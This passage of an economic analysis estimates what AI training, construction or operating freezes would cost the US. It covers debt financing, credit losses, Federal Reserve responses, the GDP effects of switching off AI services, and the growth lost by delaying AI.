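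TS Lombard gives three reasons for expecting only a mild recession. Private borrowing has grown much less than it did before the 2008 crisis, and the Federal Reserve has room to cut rates. Lower rates would also help those who did worst during the boom, including poorer households and home builders. Low interest rates led to a housing boom after the dot-com crash, and TS Lombard thinks something similar could happen again.

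The firm worries most that companies might respond to a crash by replacing workers with AI. Businesses often automate when they need to cut costs, and employment could then recover slowly even after GDP had returned to normal. This could still happen under a construction freeze, because existing AI would remain available, but the shortage of computing capacity would limit how many companies could automate at once.

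### The Federal Reserve's own scenarios

The Federal Reserve has started to study what could go wrong. On November 16, 2026, its chairman, Kevin Warsh, described three ways that AI could affect the economy, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026):

- AI raises productivity and the gains reach both workers and owners. Growth stays above its long-run average, and the economy remains close to full employment.
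- Growth is high, but AI replaces many workers and unemployment rises.
- AI disappoints. Expected returns and share prices fall, the economy slows, and unemployment rises more noticeably.

Warsh said that in the last scenario the economy would eventually recover, "but without the productivity gains". A freeze could cause the same fall in share prices and slowdown while AI was still succeeding, but the productivity gains would only be delayed.

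Warsh gave no figures or probabilities for the three scenarios. According to Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, he called them illustrative and said many other outcomes were possible, probably including the one that will turn out to be most accurate. None of the three involves a government stopping AI investment.

### Debt

The hyperscalers used to pay for data centers mostly out of profits, but now they and other AI companies borrow heavily. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in November that complicated financing makes it harder to tell who would lose money if a borrower failed. AI-related borrowing will probably exceed $800 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026).

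TS Lombard expects AI companies to issue about $700 billion of new bonds in 2027, including $400 billion from the hyperscalers. By the end of that year, it expects the rest of the industry to owe about $545 billion in bonds, $920 billion in bank loans and $650 billion in private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks).

Many of these loans depend on an AI laboratory's promise to rent computing capacity for several years. A data-center company uses the rental contract to borrow money and builds the data center. The laboratory doesn't make a profit, so it can pay the rent only as long as investors keep giving it money. Some of that money comes from companies that sell to it. More than 55 percent of investment in AI companies comes from other AI companies, according to research by the Bank for International Settlements that 董 cites. Nvidia also lends its customers money to buy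 its chips.

Because of this chain, TS Lombard thinks that slower growth in AI spending could be enough to cause financial trouble, much as the subprime mortgage crisis began when house prices stopped rising quickly. A freeze would be a far larger shock than a slowdown.

### Meta's Hyperion project

Hyperion, Meta's data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, shows how a company can build a data center without recording most of the debt. The project costs about $30 billion. Meta sold 80 percent of it to the investment firm Blue Owl, and the two companies own it through a joint venture called Beignet. The joint venture borrowed $27 billion, and Meta backed the loan by committing to rent the data center for 20 years.

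Meta's rental agreement consists of five four-year leases. A tenant generally has to record only the lease period it is reasonably certain to use, so only a small part of the 20-year commitment appears on Meta's balance sheet. Companies often borrow through off-balance-sheet vehicles, which are separate businesses like Beignet. TS Lombard estimates that the AI industry has $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion in hidden liabilities of this kind.

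Debt covers about 90 percent of Hyperion's cost. If the half-built site lost more than about 10 percent of its value in a freeze, selling it would not repay the lenders in full. They would depend on Meta, which could afford to pay from its large advertising profits. If the contracts still required Meta to pay after the government forbade it to finish the data center, Meta's shareholders would bear the loss. If a government order released Meta from its commitment, the loss would fall first on the joint venture's owners and then on its lenders.

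Other borrowers lack the backing of a company like Meta. Neoclouds rent out AI computing capacity, often to AI laboratories. Some already pay up to 15 percent interest, which shows that lenders consider them risky. TS Lombard lists neoclouds among the companies most likely to run into trouble, along with Oracle, independent AI laboratories, and construction and equipment suppliers.

### The size of the credit losses

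TS Lombard's estimate of credit losses comes from a simple calculation. AI-related debt totals about $2.9 trillion by the end of 2027, and about a quarter of it is at risk. Borrowers default on 35 percent of the risky debt between 2028 and 2030, and lenders recover 25 to 50 percent of what those borrowers owe:

$2.9 trillion × 0.25 × 0.35 × (0.50 to 0.75) ≈ $125 billion to $190 billion

That is at most 0.6 percent of GDP, and tiny compared with the $20 trillion that shareholders would lose. TS Lombard concludes that the financial system could absorb it.

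A stop order could cause larger losses. Half-built data centers would produce no income, and their owners could not finish them and lease them out. If half of the debt were at risk and borrowers defaulted on 60 percent of that half, the same formula would give losses of about $435 billion to $650 billion. These shares are illustrative, but they show how much TS Lombard's reassuring conclusion depends on most borrowers being able to keep paying.

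Who lends the money matters as well as how much they lend. Several stock market bubbles since the Second World War have burst without causing a financial crisis, but bubbles financed with debt have been more dangerous, according to Basis Point Insight's *Will the AI Bubble Trigger a Financial Crisis?*. Banks lend to the private credit funds that lend to data-center builders, so a fund's losses could reach the banks as well as its investors. Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, sees this kind of complexity as the Federal Reserve's new challenge.

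A bank that lost money on data centers might lend less to farms, shops and home builders. That would weaken the recovery in other investment that both Furman's estimate and TS Lombard's mild recession depend on.

### How an ordered freeze differs from a bust

A bust happens because investors learn that AI earns less than they had hoped. A construction freeze would not be evidence of that. Customers would still want AI services, and existing data centers could charge more for them. In a bust, loans for both finished and unfinished data centers would lose value, but in a freeze, loans for finished ones might become safer while loans for unfinished ones became much riskier.

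This difference would help a neocloud whose sites are mostly open and hurt one that has borrowed to build. A training freeze would be harder on the laboratories, because investors who fund them to develop better models might stop.

A freeze would also stop more construction than a bust. After a crash, companies with plenty of cash can keep building, and some take advantage of lower prices, but Sanders's bill would make even the richest company stop. Suppliers would lose all their American data-center orders at once, and no stronger company could buy and finish a bankrupt company's site.

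Advance notice could soften the shock or make it worse. If Congress announced the freeze six months ahead, lenders could renegotiate loans and builders could look for other work. But companies would also hurry to install chips before the deadline, which would push up prices and AI spending just before both collapsed and partly defeat the purpose of the freeze. Lenders might also refuse new loans as soon as the bill seemed likely to pass, and construction would then stop before the freeze began.

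A believable end date would help more. A site with land, a power connection and a half-finished building would still be valuable if work could resume in two years, so a bank would have good reason to wait for repayment. Chips stored in a warehouse would lose more of their value as newer models came out. Under Sanders's open-ended bill, lenders could not be sure that waiting would be worthwhile.

The government could also support the stopped projects directly, since it would know exactly which ones they were. At an interest rate of 7 percent, paying the interest on Hyperion's $27 billion debt would cost about $1.9 billion a year. Paying it on the roughly $725 billion of debt that TS Lombard considers at risk would cost around $50 billion a year, or $100 billion over a two-year freeze. That is less than the credit losses TS Lombard expects. The government could recover some of the money by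 lending it instead of giving it away, but taxpayers would carry the risk that the projects never restarted.

A freeze and a bust could also happen together. TS Lombard lists tighter regulation among six possible causes of a crash. It also reports that about 55 percent of Americans want AI development to slow down, while 13 percent oppose this.

### How far the Federal Reserve could cut rates

Both TS Lombard and Furman assume the Federal Reserve would respond to weaker demand. Its benchmark rate is between 3.75 and 4 percent, so it could cut by almost 4 percentage points before reaching zero. In 2001 it cut by 4.75 points, from 6.5 to 1.75 percent.

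Inflation makes that room harder to use. Consumer prices rose 3.8 percent in the year to October 2026 on the measure the Federal Reserve uses for its 2 percent target (EconoTimes, *U.S. Inflation Data Show Prices Rising Ahead of January 2027 Fed Meeting*, 2026). After inflation, the benchmark rate is already close to zero. Two of the twelve policymakers who voted in late October wanted to raise it (Rainey, *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*, 2026), and traders were betting on a December increase (Gioino, *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*, 2026).

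A standard rule shows how much difference inflation makes. Suppose the economy is now producing as much as it can without adding to inflation, and the normal interest rate after inflation is 1 percent. One common version of the rule is then:

rate = 1 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) − percentage loss of GDP

| Situation | Inflation | Rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 3.8% | 5.7% |
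| Furman's reversal, second year | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| 2% loss of GDP | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| 2% loss of GDP | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 2% loss of GDP | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The rule calls for an interest rate well above the current one, so even a 2 percent loss of GDP would justify almost no cut unless inflation also fell. But Furman's simulation does not require an actual cut, because it compares the economy with and without the boom. Canceling a rate increase therefore helps in the same way as a cut. Several policymakers are ready to raise rates, and the Federal Reserve would probably respond to a freeze first by canceling those increases.

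A construction freeze should also reduce inflation. Many of Warsh's colleagues blame data centers for faster price increases, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026). AI companies compete with other buyers for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper, and smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record, Inquisitr reports. *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat* (Duprey, 2026) describes a similar warning from a president of the New York Federal Reserve that AI spending is pushing the central bank toward higher rates. A freeze would remove some of that pressure, although the price of renting existing AI capacity would probably rise.

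Warsh might want to cut interest rates sooner than the rule suggests. He has argued that AI will raise productivity, which would let the economy grow quickly without causing inflation. A freeze would weaken his argument by delaying those productivity gains. He has also promised to contain inflation, and in October he said AI's path could be "very bumpy", according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026).

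Mortgages and business loans depend more on long-term interest rates, which the Federal Reserve does not set directly. TS Lombard expects these rates to fall a lot after a bust. In a freeze, AI companies would need to borrow much less than the $700 billion they would otherwise raise by issuing bonds in 2027, which would leave more money for other borrowers. Long-term rates could therefore fall even if the Federal Reserve did nothing, though not if the government borrowed heavily to support the industry.

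### The loss over two years

Converting these estimates to dollars requires adding up the output lost in each year. In Furman's reversal, GDP is 0.5 percent below its old path in the first year and 0.75 percent below it in the second, for a total of 1.25 percent of one year's GDP. In an economy of about $33.6 trillion, that is about $0.4 trillion.

TS Lombard's scenario leads to a larger total, which depends on how quickly the loss builds up:

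| Scenario | Loss in first year | Loss in second year | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman's reversal | 0.5% of GDP | 0.75% of GDP | $0.4 trillion |
| 2% loss that builds up during the first year | 1% of GDP | 2% of GDP | $1.0 trillion |
| 2% loss throughout | 2% of GDP | 2% of GDP | $1.3 trillion |

The estimated GDP loss of $0.4 trillion to $1.3 trillion is roughly $3,000 to $10,000 per American household. The $20 trillion fall in share values should not be added to this loss, because the estimate already includes the resulting cut in spending. Credit losses reduce GDP only if they lead lenders to lend less or households and companies to spend less.

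If markets reacted to a training freeze as McCluskey predicts, the loss would be near the middle or upper part of this range. If companies also stopped their above-trend spending on data centers, the direct loss and the fall in household spending would total 1.2 to 1.7 percent of GDP a year, or about $0.8 trillion to $1.1 trillion over two years, not counting any offset from lower interest rates. A construction freeze with a believable end date could cost much less if share prices held up.

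The total also depends on what would have happened without a freeze. In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), Jared Bernstein, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under Joe Biden, tells Krugman that the AI boom is "probably a bubble", while Krugman says he is surprisingly uncertain. Suppose a freeze began in January 2027 and reduced GDP by 2 percent for two years, but the bust that TS Lombard expects would have caused the same 2 percent loss starting in January 2028. The freeze would then account for only the first year's loss, about $0.7 trillion instead of $1.3 trillion.

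## Switching off data centers that are already running

In the busts that Furman and TS Lombard model, companies stop ordering chips, but the chips they already own keep working. An operating freeze would switch off most of those existing chips. It would cause the losses of a construction freeze and also take away AI services that people and businesses use every day.

### Sales and users

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which would amount to $68 billion over a year (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50 percent to $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). At the end of November, its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier (EconoTimes,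 *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). At these rates, the two companies together sell about $118 billion of AI services a year, or 0.35 percent of US GDP.

That total leaves out what Google, Meta and smaller companies earn from AI, as well as Microsoft's own sales of OpenAI's models. OpenAI has received no share of those sales since the two companies renegotiated their deal in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The total may also soon be out of date. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times its revenue for the same period of 2025, although growth slowed in the third quarter.

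OpenAI alone has around one billion users. Carpinelli and colleagues note that generative AI passed a billion users within three years of ChatGPT's launch, while the internet took about 15 years to reach a similar number. Business use is harder to judge. The Census Bureau's regular survey shows that a rising share of firms use AI, and that large firms use it more than small ones. But Soto and colleagues point to other surveys suggesting that most of this use is still shallow. A firm whose staff occasionally draft emails with a chatbot would hardly notice a freeze, while one that relies on AI to write its software might miss deadlines within days.

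### What AI chips do all day

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, or 12 million if companies take longer than expected to install new chips.

The central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million of those units used by the five leading AI developers. OpenAI used the most, 1.7 million, closely followed by Google DeepMind. OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training that year.

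The other 10 million units had many uses. Google says about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, which rents capacity to other companies and runs Google's models for business customers. In mid-2025, roughly half of Meta's chips ran recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram and Facebook. Other companies use AI chips to run free downloadable models, generate images and video, or do research in biology and robotics. An operating freeze would therefore damage businesses that few people think of as AI companies, including much of the online advertising industry.

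Ordinary cloud computing, such as web hosting and company databases, mostly runs on different machines from AI. A freeze aimed at AI chips could leave it running, but closing every large data center would shut it down too and cost far more. The three largest public clouds earned about $350 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and Carpinelli and colleagues think most of it still came from conventional services.

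### What a 90 or 99 percent cut would leave

The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. At that pace, a 90 percent cut would take the world back about two years, to its capacity in late 2024, and a 99 percent cut would undo about four years of growth.

Based on OpenAI's figures, losing 90 percent of its end-of-2025 capacity would leave the company with about 174,000 units, more than the 103,000 it had at the end of 2023. Losing 99 percent would leave it with 17,000.

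Cutting computing capacity to its 2024 level would not return AI services to their 2024 level, because companies now get more work out of each chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If agents kept their share of the remaining chips, a 90 percent cut in computing capacity would leave a little under half the agent capacity of a year earlier.

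How much users lost would depend on which chips stayed on. The table uses the 16 million units running at the end of 2025 and assumes that the five leading developers used half of theirs for inference.

| Who gets the remaining chips | Leading developers' inference left after a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Every use shrinks equally | 10% | 1% |
| Each developer stops training and uses all its remaining chips for inference | 20% | 2% |
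| The world's remaining chips all serve these developers' users | about 50% | about 5% |

After a 90 percent cut, a government could keep about half of today's chatbot and agent services running if it ended every other use of AI chips. A 99 percent cut would leave enough capacity for only a short list of essential users.

A government could auction permits to operate chips, so that the remaining capacity went to the highest bidders. An advertiser might then outbid a hospital, so the government would probably have to set aside some capacity before the auction. AI companies could stretch the rest by sending easy questions to smaller models or limiting requests at busy times. Carpinelli and colleagues expect companies to use both methods if demand exceeds capacity, even without a freeze.

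Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, so enforcement would be simpler than in most industries. But inspectors would need to check that a company allowed to serve hospitals was not training a new model on the same chips. Buterin's proposal avoids that problem by stopping all industrial AI machines together, but this also makes it impossible to keep some data centers running while others are shut off.

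### How AI services enter GDP

AI services count directly toward GDP when someone buys them for final use. A household's ChatGPT subscription is consumption. If a French company rents an AI model that runs in Virginia, the sale is an American export. US exports of computer services, which include conventional cloud services, reached an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

When an American carmaker pays for AI, statisticians treat the service as an input to the car. They count only the car in GDP, because counting both would count the same value twice. Losing the AI in a freeze would lower GDP only if the company made fewer or worse cars, or had to use extra workers and materials that could have produced something else.

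Carpinelli and colleagues estimate what new data centers could add to GDP from the costs and rental price of a single server rack. A rack with 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and about $190,000 a year to run. In October 2025, cloud companies advertised equivalent racks for rent at $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. Allowing for costs they could not measure, the economists conclude that a rack pays for itself in about a year. The yearly revenue of new data centers would then be about as large as the investment in them, and could begin adding to GDP within months.

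Their estimate assumes that data centers are fully used, that customers pay advertised prices, and that most sales go to final users. The price assumption looks too generous. In its model, Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per hour for each H100-equivalent in 2024, because large customers get discounts on long contracts. The rack holds about 182 such units, so its yearly income would be:

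182 × 8,760 hours × $1.95 ≈ $3.1 million

At that price, the rack's yearly sales are about 70 percent of its cost, and it pays for itself in about a year and a half.

Based on Furman's import shares, installing a rack adds about $1.5 million to US GDP once. Renting it to final users adds at least $3 million every year, nearly all of it produced in the United States. Per rack, an operating freeze would therefore reduce US output in its first year by at least twice as much as a construction freeze.

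Actual sales are lower than this calculation suggests. The five hyperscalers invested more than $400 billion in 2025, so their new data centers should soon be selling several hundred billion dollars of services a year, but OpenAI and Anthropic together sell $118 billion. Some of the difference is cloud revenue from other customers. Much of the rest arises because companies use capacity for training or for ranking advertisements, which brings in money later or indirectly. The estimate by Carpinelli and colleagues is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

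### The standard first estimate

Economists have a simple rule for estimating how much an economy loses when one industry becomes less productive. It is called Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten, who published it in 1978:

percentage loss of GDP ≈ industry's sales as a share of GDP × percentage loss in the industry

*How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) gives the example of oil. If oil producers' sales are 2 percent of GDP and they produce 1 percent less from the same inputs, GDP falls by about 0.02 percent, the product of the two percentages. Multiplying them works because in a competitive market the price of a product reflects what one more unit is worth to its buyers. The calculation needs no information about supply chains or substitutes.

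For AI, the sales share is 0.35 percent:

- A 90 percent cut costs 0.35 × 0.90 ≈ 0.3 percent of GDP, or about $110 billion a year.
- A 99 percent cut costs 0.35 × 0.99 ≈ 0.35 percent of GDP, or about $120 billion a year.

By this estimate, losing nearly all AI services would cost about as much as the direct loss from ending above-trend data center construction.

The rule is accurate only for small changes, because the price shows what the last unit is worth. Of two people who pay $20 a month for a chatbot, one might cancel if the price rose to $21 and the other might keep paying up to $500. Under the rule, each loses $20 a month if the chatbot is shut off.

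### Why a sudden, large loss costs more

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares Walmart with the electricity industry. Losing a large part of the electricity industry would do more damage, because factories, hospitals and Walmart itself need electricity, while Walmart's customers could go to other shops. Hulten's theorem predicts equal damage because each has sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP.

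The correction to the rule accounts for how an industry's share of spending changes during a shortage. World oil sales rose from 2 percent of GDP in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980, because buyers could not easily do without oil and paid much higher prices. Averaging the shares before and after the shock, instead of using only the share before it, raises the estimated loss from the oil shocks from 0.23 to 0.61 percent of world output.

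The same reasoning can be applied to AI with a standard formula. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily users can replace AI with something else, such as human labor or older software. A high number means that replacement is easy. When the elasticity is 0.5, the formula is:

remaining GDP = 1 ÷ (1 + sales share × (1 ÷ remaining fraction of AI − 1))

With a sales share of 0.0035 and a tenth of AI left, GDP falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.0035 × 9), or about 97 percent, of its old level. The table gives results for other elasticities and shows how much the price of the remaining AI would rise if users could bid for it.

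| Elasticity of substitution | GDP loss, 90% cut | Price of remaining AI | GDP loss, 99% cut | Price of remaining AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (the simple rule) | 0.3% | unchanged | 0.35% | unchanged |
| 2 | 0.5% | 3 times higher | 0.6% | 10 times higher |
| 1 | 0.8% | 10 times higher | 1.6% | 100 times higher |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 90 times higher | 26% | 5,500 times higher |

The damage from switching off the last few percent of data-center capacity depends on how hard AI is to replace. It is small if AI is easy to replace, but if AI is hard to replace, a 99 percent cut could do several times as much damage as a 90 percent cut.

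Baqaee and Farhi cite studies that find elasticities of substitution between production inputs well below 1 over a few years, and sometimes close to zero. Those studies would support using the bottom row, but its prices are hard to believe. After a 99 percent cut, a service that costs $20 a month today would cost about $110,000 a month, and very few people would pay that for a chatbot when they could hire someone instead.

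Another reason to reject a loss of 26 percent is that the American economy functioned in 2022 with almost no generative AI. Soto and colleagues found in July 2026 that productivity growth had not clearly sped up even in the industries most exposed to AI. Removing a technology can't reduce output by much more than the technology has added, except while people relearn how to work without it.

That relearning could still be expensive. A company that has replaced its junior programmers with AI agents cannot rehire them in a week, and it may have no one who understands all the code the agents wrote. The elasticity would probably be lowest in the first weeks of a freeze and rise as firms hired people and brought back older software. Losses near 3 percent of GDP are conceivable for a short time after a 90 percent cut. Over a full year, an elasticity of 1 or more seems more likely, which would mean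 a loss of 0.3 to 0.8 percent of GDP.

The sales share may be too low, however, because it counts only two companies. Another measure of AI's size values all AI chips at what they would cost to rent. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that about half of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. If that holds for AI chips, and they rent for $1.95 an hour per unit, the chips in the United States had a rental value of about $140 billion a year at the end of 2025. With 2.6-fold growth since then, their rental value would now be about $350 billion a year, or 1 percent of GDP.

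With that larger share, a 90 percent cut would reduce GDP by 0.9 percent under the simple rule and by 2.3 percent with an elasticity of 1. For a 99 percent cut, the losses would be 1.0 and 4.5 percent. These figures include chips used for training, and switching those off would do less harm to today's customers.

Baqaee reports that when Belgian manufacturers lose suppliers who account for 1 percent of their purchases, their cost per unit rises by around 0.3 percent and stays higher for at least three years. If American firms lost AI suppliers worth 0.35 percent of their costs, their costs would rise by about 0.1 percent at the same ratio. This probably understates the effect of an operating freeze, because a Belgian firm that loses one supplier can usually turn to a competitor, but a freeze would switch off the competitors too.

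### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's ChatGPT ban is the best-studied case of a government suddenly blocking a popular AI service. The country's data protection authority imposed the ban on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns and lifted it near the end of the month.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in activity in Italy with the change in Austria and France, so that anything affecting all three countries would cancel out. They found that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered.

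The 50 percent drop was in releases alone, the finished versions of a program that users can download. The average programmer had only a 2.4 percent chance of publishing one on a given day, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points among programmers who listed an employer or other organization. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly, and programmers who listed no organization showed no effect.

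Kreitmeir and Raschky then replaced that study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), and reached a different conclusion. They followed more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They found no systematic change in the overall output of experienced programmers, only a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days, and the quality of their work rose.

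One possible explanation is that ChatGPT made too many mistakes. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite research in which 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were wrong and users often failed to notice. Beginners may have lost more time to bad code than they saved.

The Italian results are weak evidence of what a freeze would do today, because the chatbot of 2023 answered questions, while current agents write and test whole programs. The ban was also easy to get around. Italians could still use Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and many people used software that hides a user's location.

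According to Baqaee and Farhi's work, firms within an industry usually compete, so losing one does little harm, while different industries often depend on each other. Italy blocked only one product, but an operating freeze would remove most of an industry and leave the economy far fewer ways to adapt.

### Users who pay nothing

GDP measures what people pay, so it misses much of the benefit of free services. OpenAI's yearly revenue of $50 billion is about $50 per user, or $4 a month, including what businesses pay. Many people would presumably want more than $4 to give up ChatGPT for a month.

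If the average user would want $10 a month to give up AI, a billion users would lose $120 billion a year in a complete shutdown, more than twice what OpenAI collects. For every 100 million Americans who use AI without paying, the loss would be $12 billion a year at $10 a month, or $60 billion at $50. These amounts are only illustrations, but they suggest that the unpriced loss could be similar to the lowest estimates of lost GDP.

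Some of these users could go back to search engines or run a small model on a laptop, which Buterin's proposal would allow. Such a model might be good enough for correcting an essay but not for a long programming task.

### The three freezes compared

A training freeze could even improve existing services, because companies could use the idle chips for inference, as in McCluskey's scenario. If OpenAI still divides its chips evenly between research and inference, stopping research would let it serve about twice as many requests.

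A construction freeze would deprive the country of the services that new data centers would have provided. If new data centers earn between 70 and 100 percent of their cost each year, then after a one-year stop to $440 billion of construction, the country would be missing services worth $300 billion to $440 billion a year. That is an upper estimate, since actual AI sales have been much lower than this calculation predicts. Still, in a long freeze, the missing services could cost more than the lost building work.

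| Freeze | Yearly GDP loss from missing services |
|---|---|
| Training | None, and possibly a small gain |
| Construction | Near zero at first, up to $440 billion after a year |
| Operating, 90% cut | $110 billion to $780 billion |
| Operating, 99% cut | $120 billion to $1.5 trillion |

The low end of each range for an operating freeze uses the simple rule and the smaller sales share, while the high end uses an elasticity of 1 and the larger share. Over two years, a 90 percent cut would cost about $0.2 trillion to $1.6 trillion in lost services. Most of that would be in addition to the $0.4 trillion to $1.3 trillion estimated for an AI bust.

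An operating freeze would also make the bust worse, because AI companies would lose the income they need to pay their bills. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months, according to the Associated Press. The $70 billion is already slightly more than a year of Anthropic's sales at the current rate. In a freeze, data-center owners could not deliver the capacity they had promised, so Anthropic might not have to pay for it. The owners would then have no rent to repay their lenders.

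The United States could reduce its losses by acting alone, but this would undermine the freeze's purpose. About half of the world's data centers are in other countries, and American customers could send their requests there. They would keep some of their AI services, but their payments would go abroad and give foreign operators more money to build with.

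## Growth lost by delaying AI

Even after a freeze ends and construction and data-center operations can resume, the economy may be poorer than it would have been, because AI developers and the companies learning to use AI will have lost time. This loss could last for decades. It could be much smaller than the other costs of a freeze or many times larger, depending on how much growth AI would have added and whether the economy catches up.

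### From a delay to a dollar figure

Suppose AI is about to raise growth from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent. An economy that produces $100 this year would produce $102.50 next year. If a freeze delays the boost by a year, it produces $102 instead. From then on it grows at 2.5 percent either way, so it stays about 0.5 percent behind until something closes the gap. In general:

percentage loss of GDP ≈ AI's addition to yearly growth × years of delay

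If the gap never closes, the loss grows along with the economy, so its present value follows the same formula as a share price:

present value = first year's loss ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

For example, a permanent loss of 0.1 percent of a $34 trillion GDP is $34 billion in the first year. If the discount rate is 5 percent and GDP grows 2 percent a year, the present value of the loss is $34 billion ÷ 0.03, or about $1.1 trillion. It would be $1.7 trillion if the difference between the two rates were 2 points, and $0.7 trillion if it were 5 points.

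### The trillion-dollar argument

In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, the economist Matt Clancy estimates the value of raising growth in US output per person from 2 to 2.1 percent for a single year. Output per person is about $90,000, so the average American would be $90 a year richer, which comes to $30.6 billion a year across 340 million people. The average American is about 40 and might work for another 25 years, which brings the total to $765 billion before discounting.

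Clancy then adds the value of longer lives. US life expectancy has tended to rise by about 0.1 years each year, and he assumes that faster progress would raise that gain by 5 percent too, adding 1.8 days to the average life. At $282,000 per year of life, the lowest figure the US health department uses, those days are worth $479 billion across the US population, which brings his total to about $1.2 trillion.

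His more detailed model, which covers 300 years, produces the same result. According to Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), the model measures the benefit of extra progress as the cash payment today that would leave people equally well off without it.

Clancy argued for spending more on research. In June 2026 the AI policy researcher Séb Krier used that argument to oppose AI pauses, in a post that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted. Krier wrote that a pause would sacrifice enormous value over time, leave more people in absolute poverty, and cause needless deaths by delaying medical advances. He accepted that a pause might be worth considering in some circumstances, but thought "the evidentiary bar for delaying technological development should obviously be pretty high" (Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier* (2026)).

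Krier gave no estimate for a pause. Clancy's trillion-dollar figure would be the right order of magnitude if a freeze lowered growth by a tenth of a percentage point and the economy never recovered the lost growth, but both conditions are uncertain.

The philosopher Toby Ord raises a different objection in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*. If progress itself eventually causes humanity's end, advancing it by a year also brings that end a year closer. People reach the better years sooner but get one year fewer in total, and Ord shows that this always leaves them worse off. In that case, a one-year pause would add a year of life at today's standard. Clancy's argument therefore works best for technologies that don't affect how long humanity survives, and people who want to pause AI believe that AI does affect it.

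### How much growth AI could add

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of more than 100. The lowest well-known estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who concluded in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) by about 0.7 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He based this on which tasks AI could do and how much money it would save on them.

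Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's approach with how quickly businesses adopted similar technologies in the past. Its economists project that AI will make GDP 1.5 percent higher by 2035, nearly 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. This adds about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth at first, falling to 0.04. The Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*.

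Other forecasters expect several times as much. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025) lists forecasts of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year from the OECD and 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs once companies have widely adopted AI. Furman told the Chinese news outlet Yicai in July 2026 that he expects growth in output per hour to rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent. He rejected the view of some people in Silicon Valley that it could reach 10 percent.

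The table shows the results of the two formulas for a one-year delay. The last column shows the result if the gap shrinks linearly to zero over five years.

| Forecast | Points added to yearly growth | Loss in the first year | Total if never recovered | Total if recovered over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | $24 billion | $0.8 trillion | $0.06 trillion |
| Congressional Budget Office | 0.1 | $34 billion | $1.1 trillion | $0.09 trillion |
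| Penn Wharton, to 2035 | 0.15 | $51 billion | $1.7 trillion | $0.13 trillion |
| Middle case, for illustration | 0.5 | $170 billion | $5.7 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| Furman, if AI explains the whole increase | 1.0 | $340 billion | $11 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | $510 billion | $17 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The estimate of growth lost to a delay changes by a factor of about 13 depending on whether the economy later catches up, almost as much as it changes between Acemoglu's forecast and Furman's.

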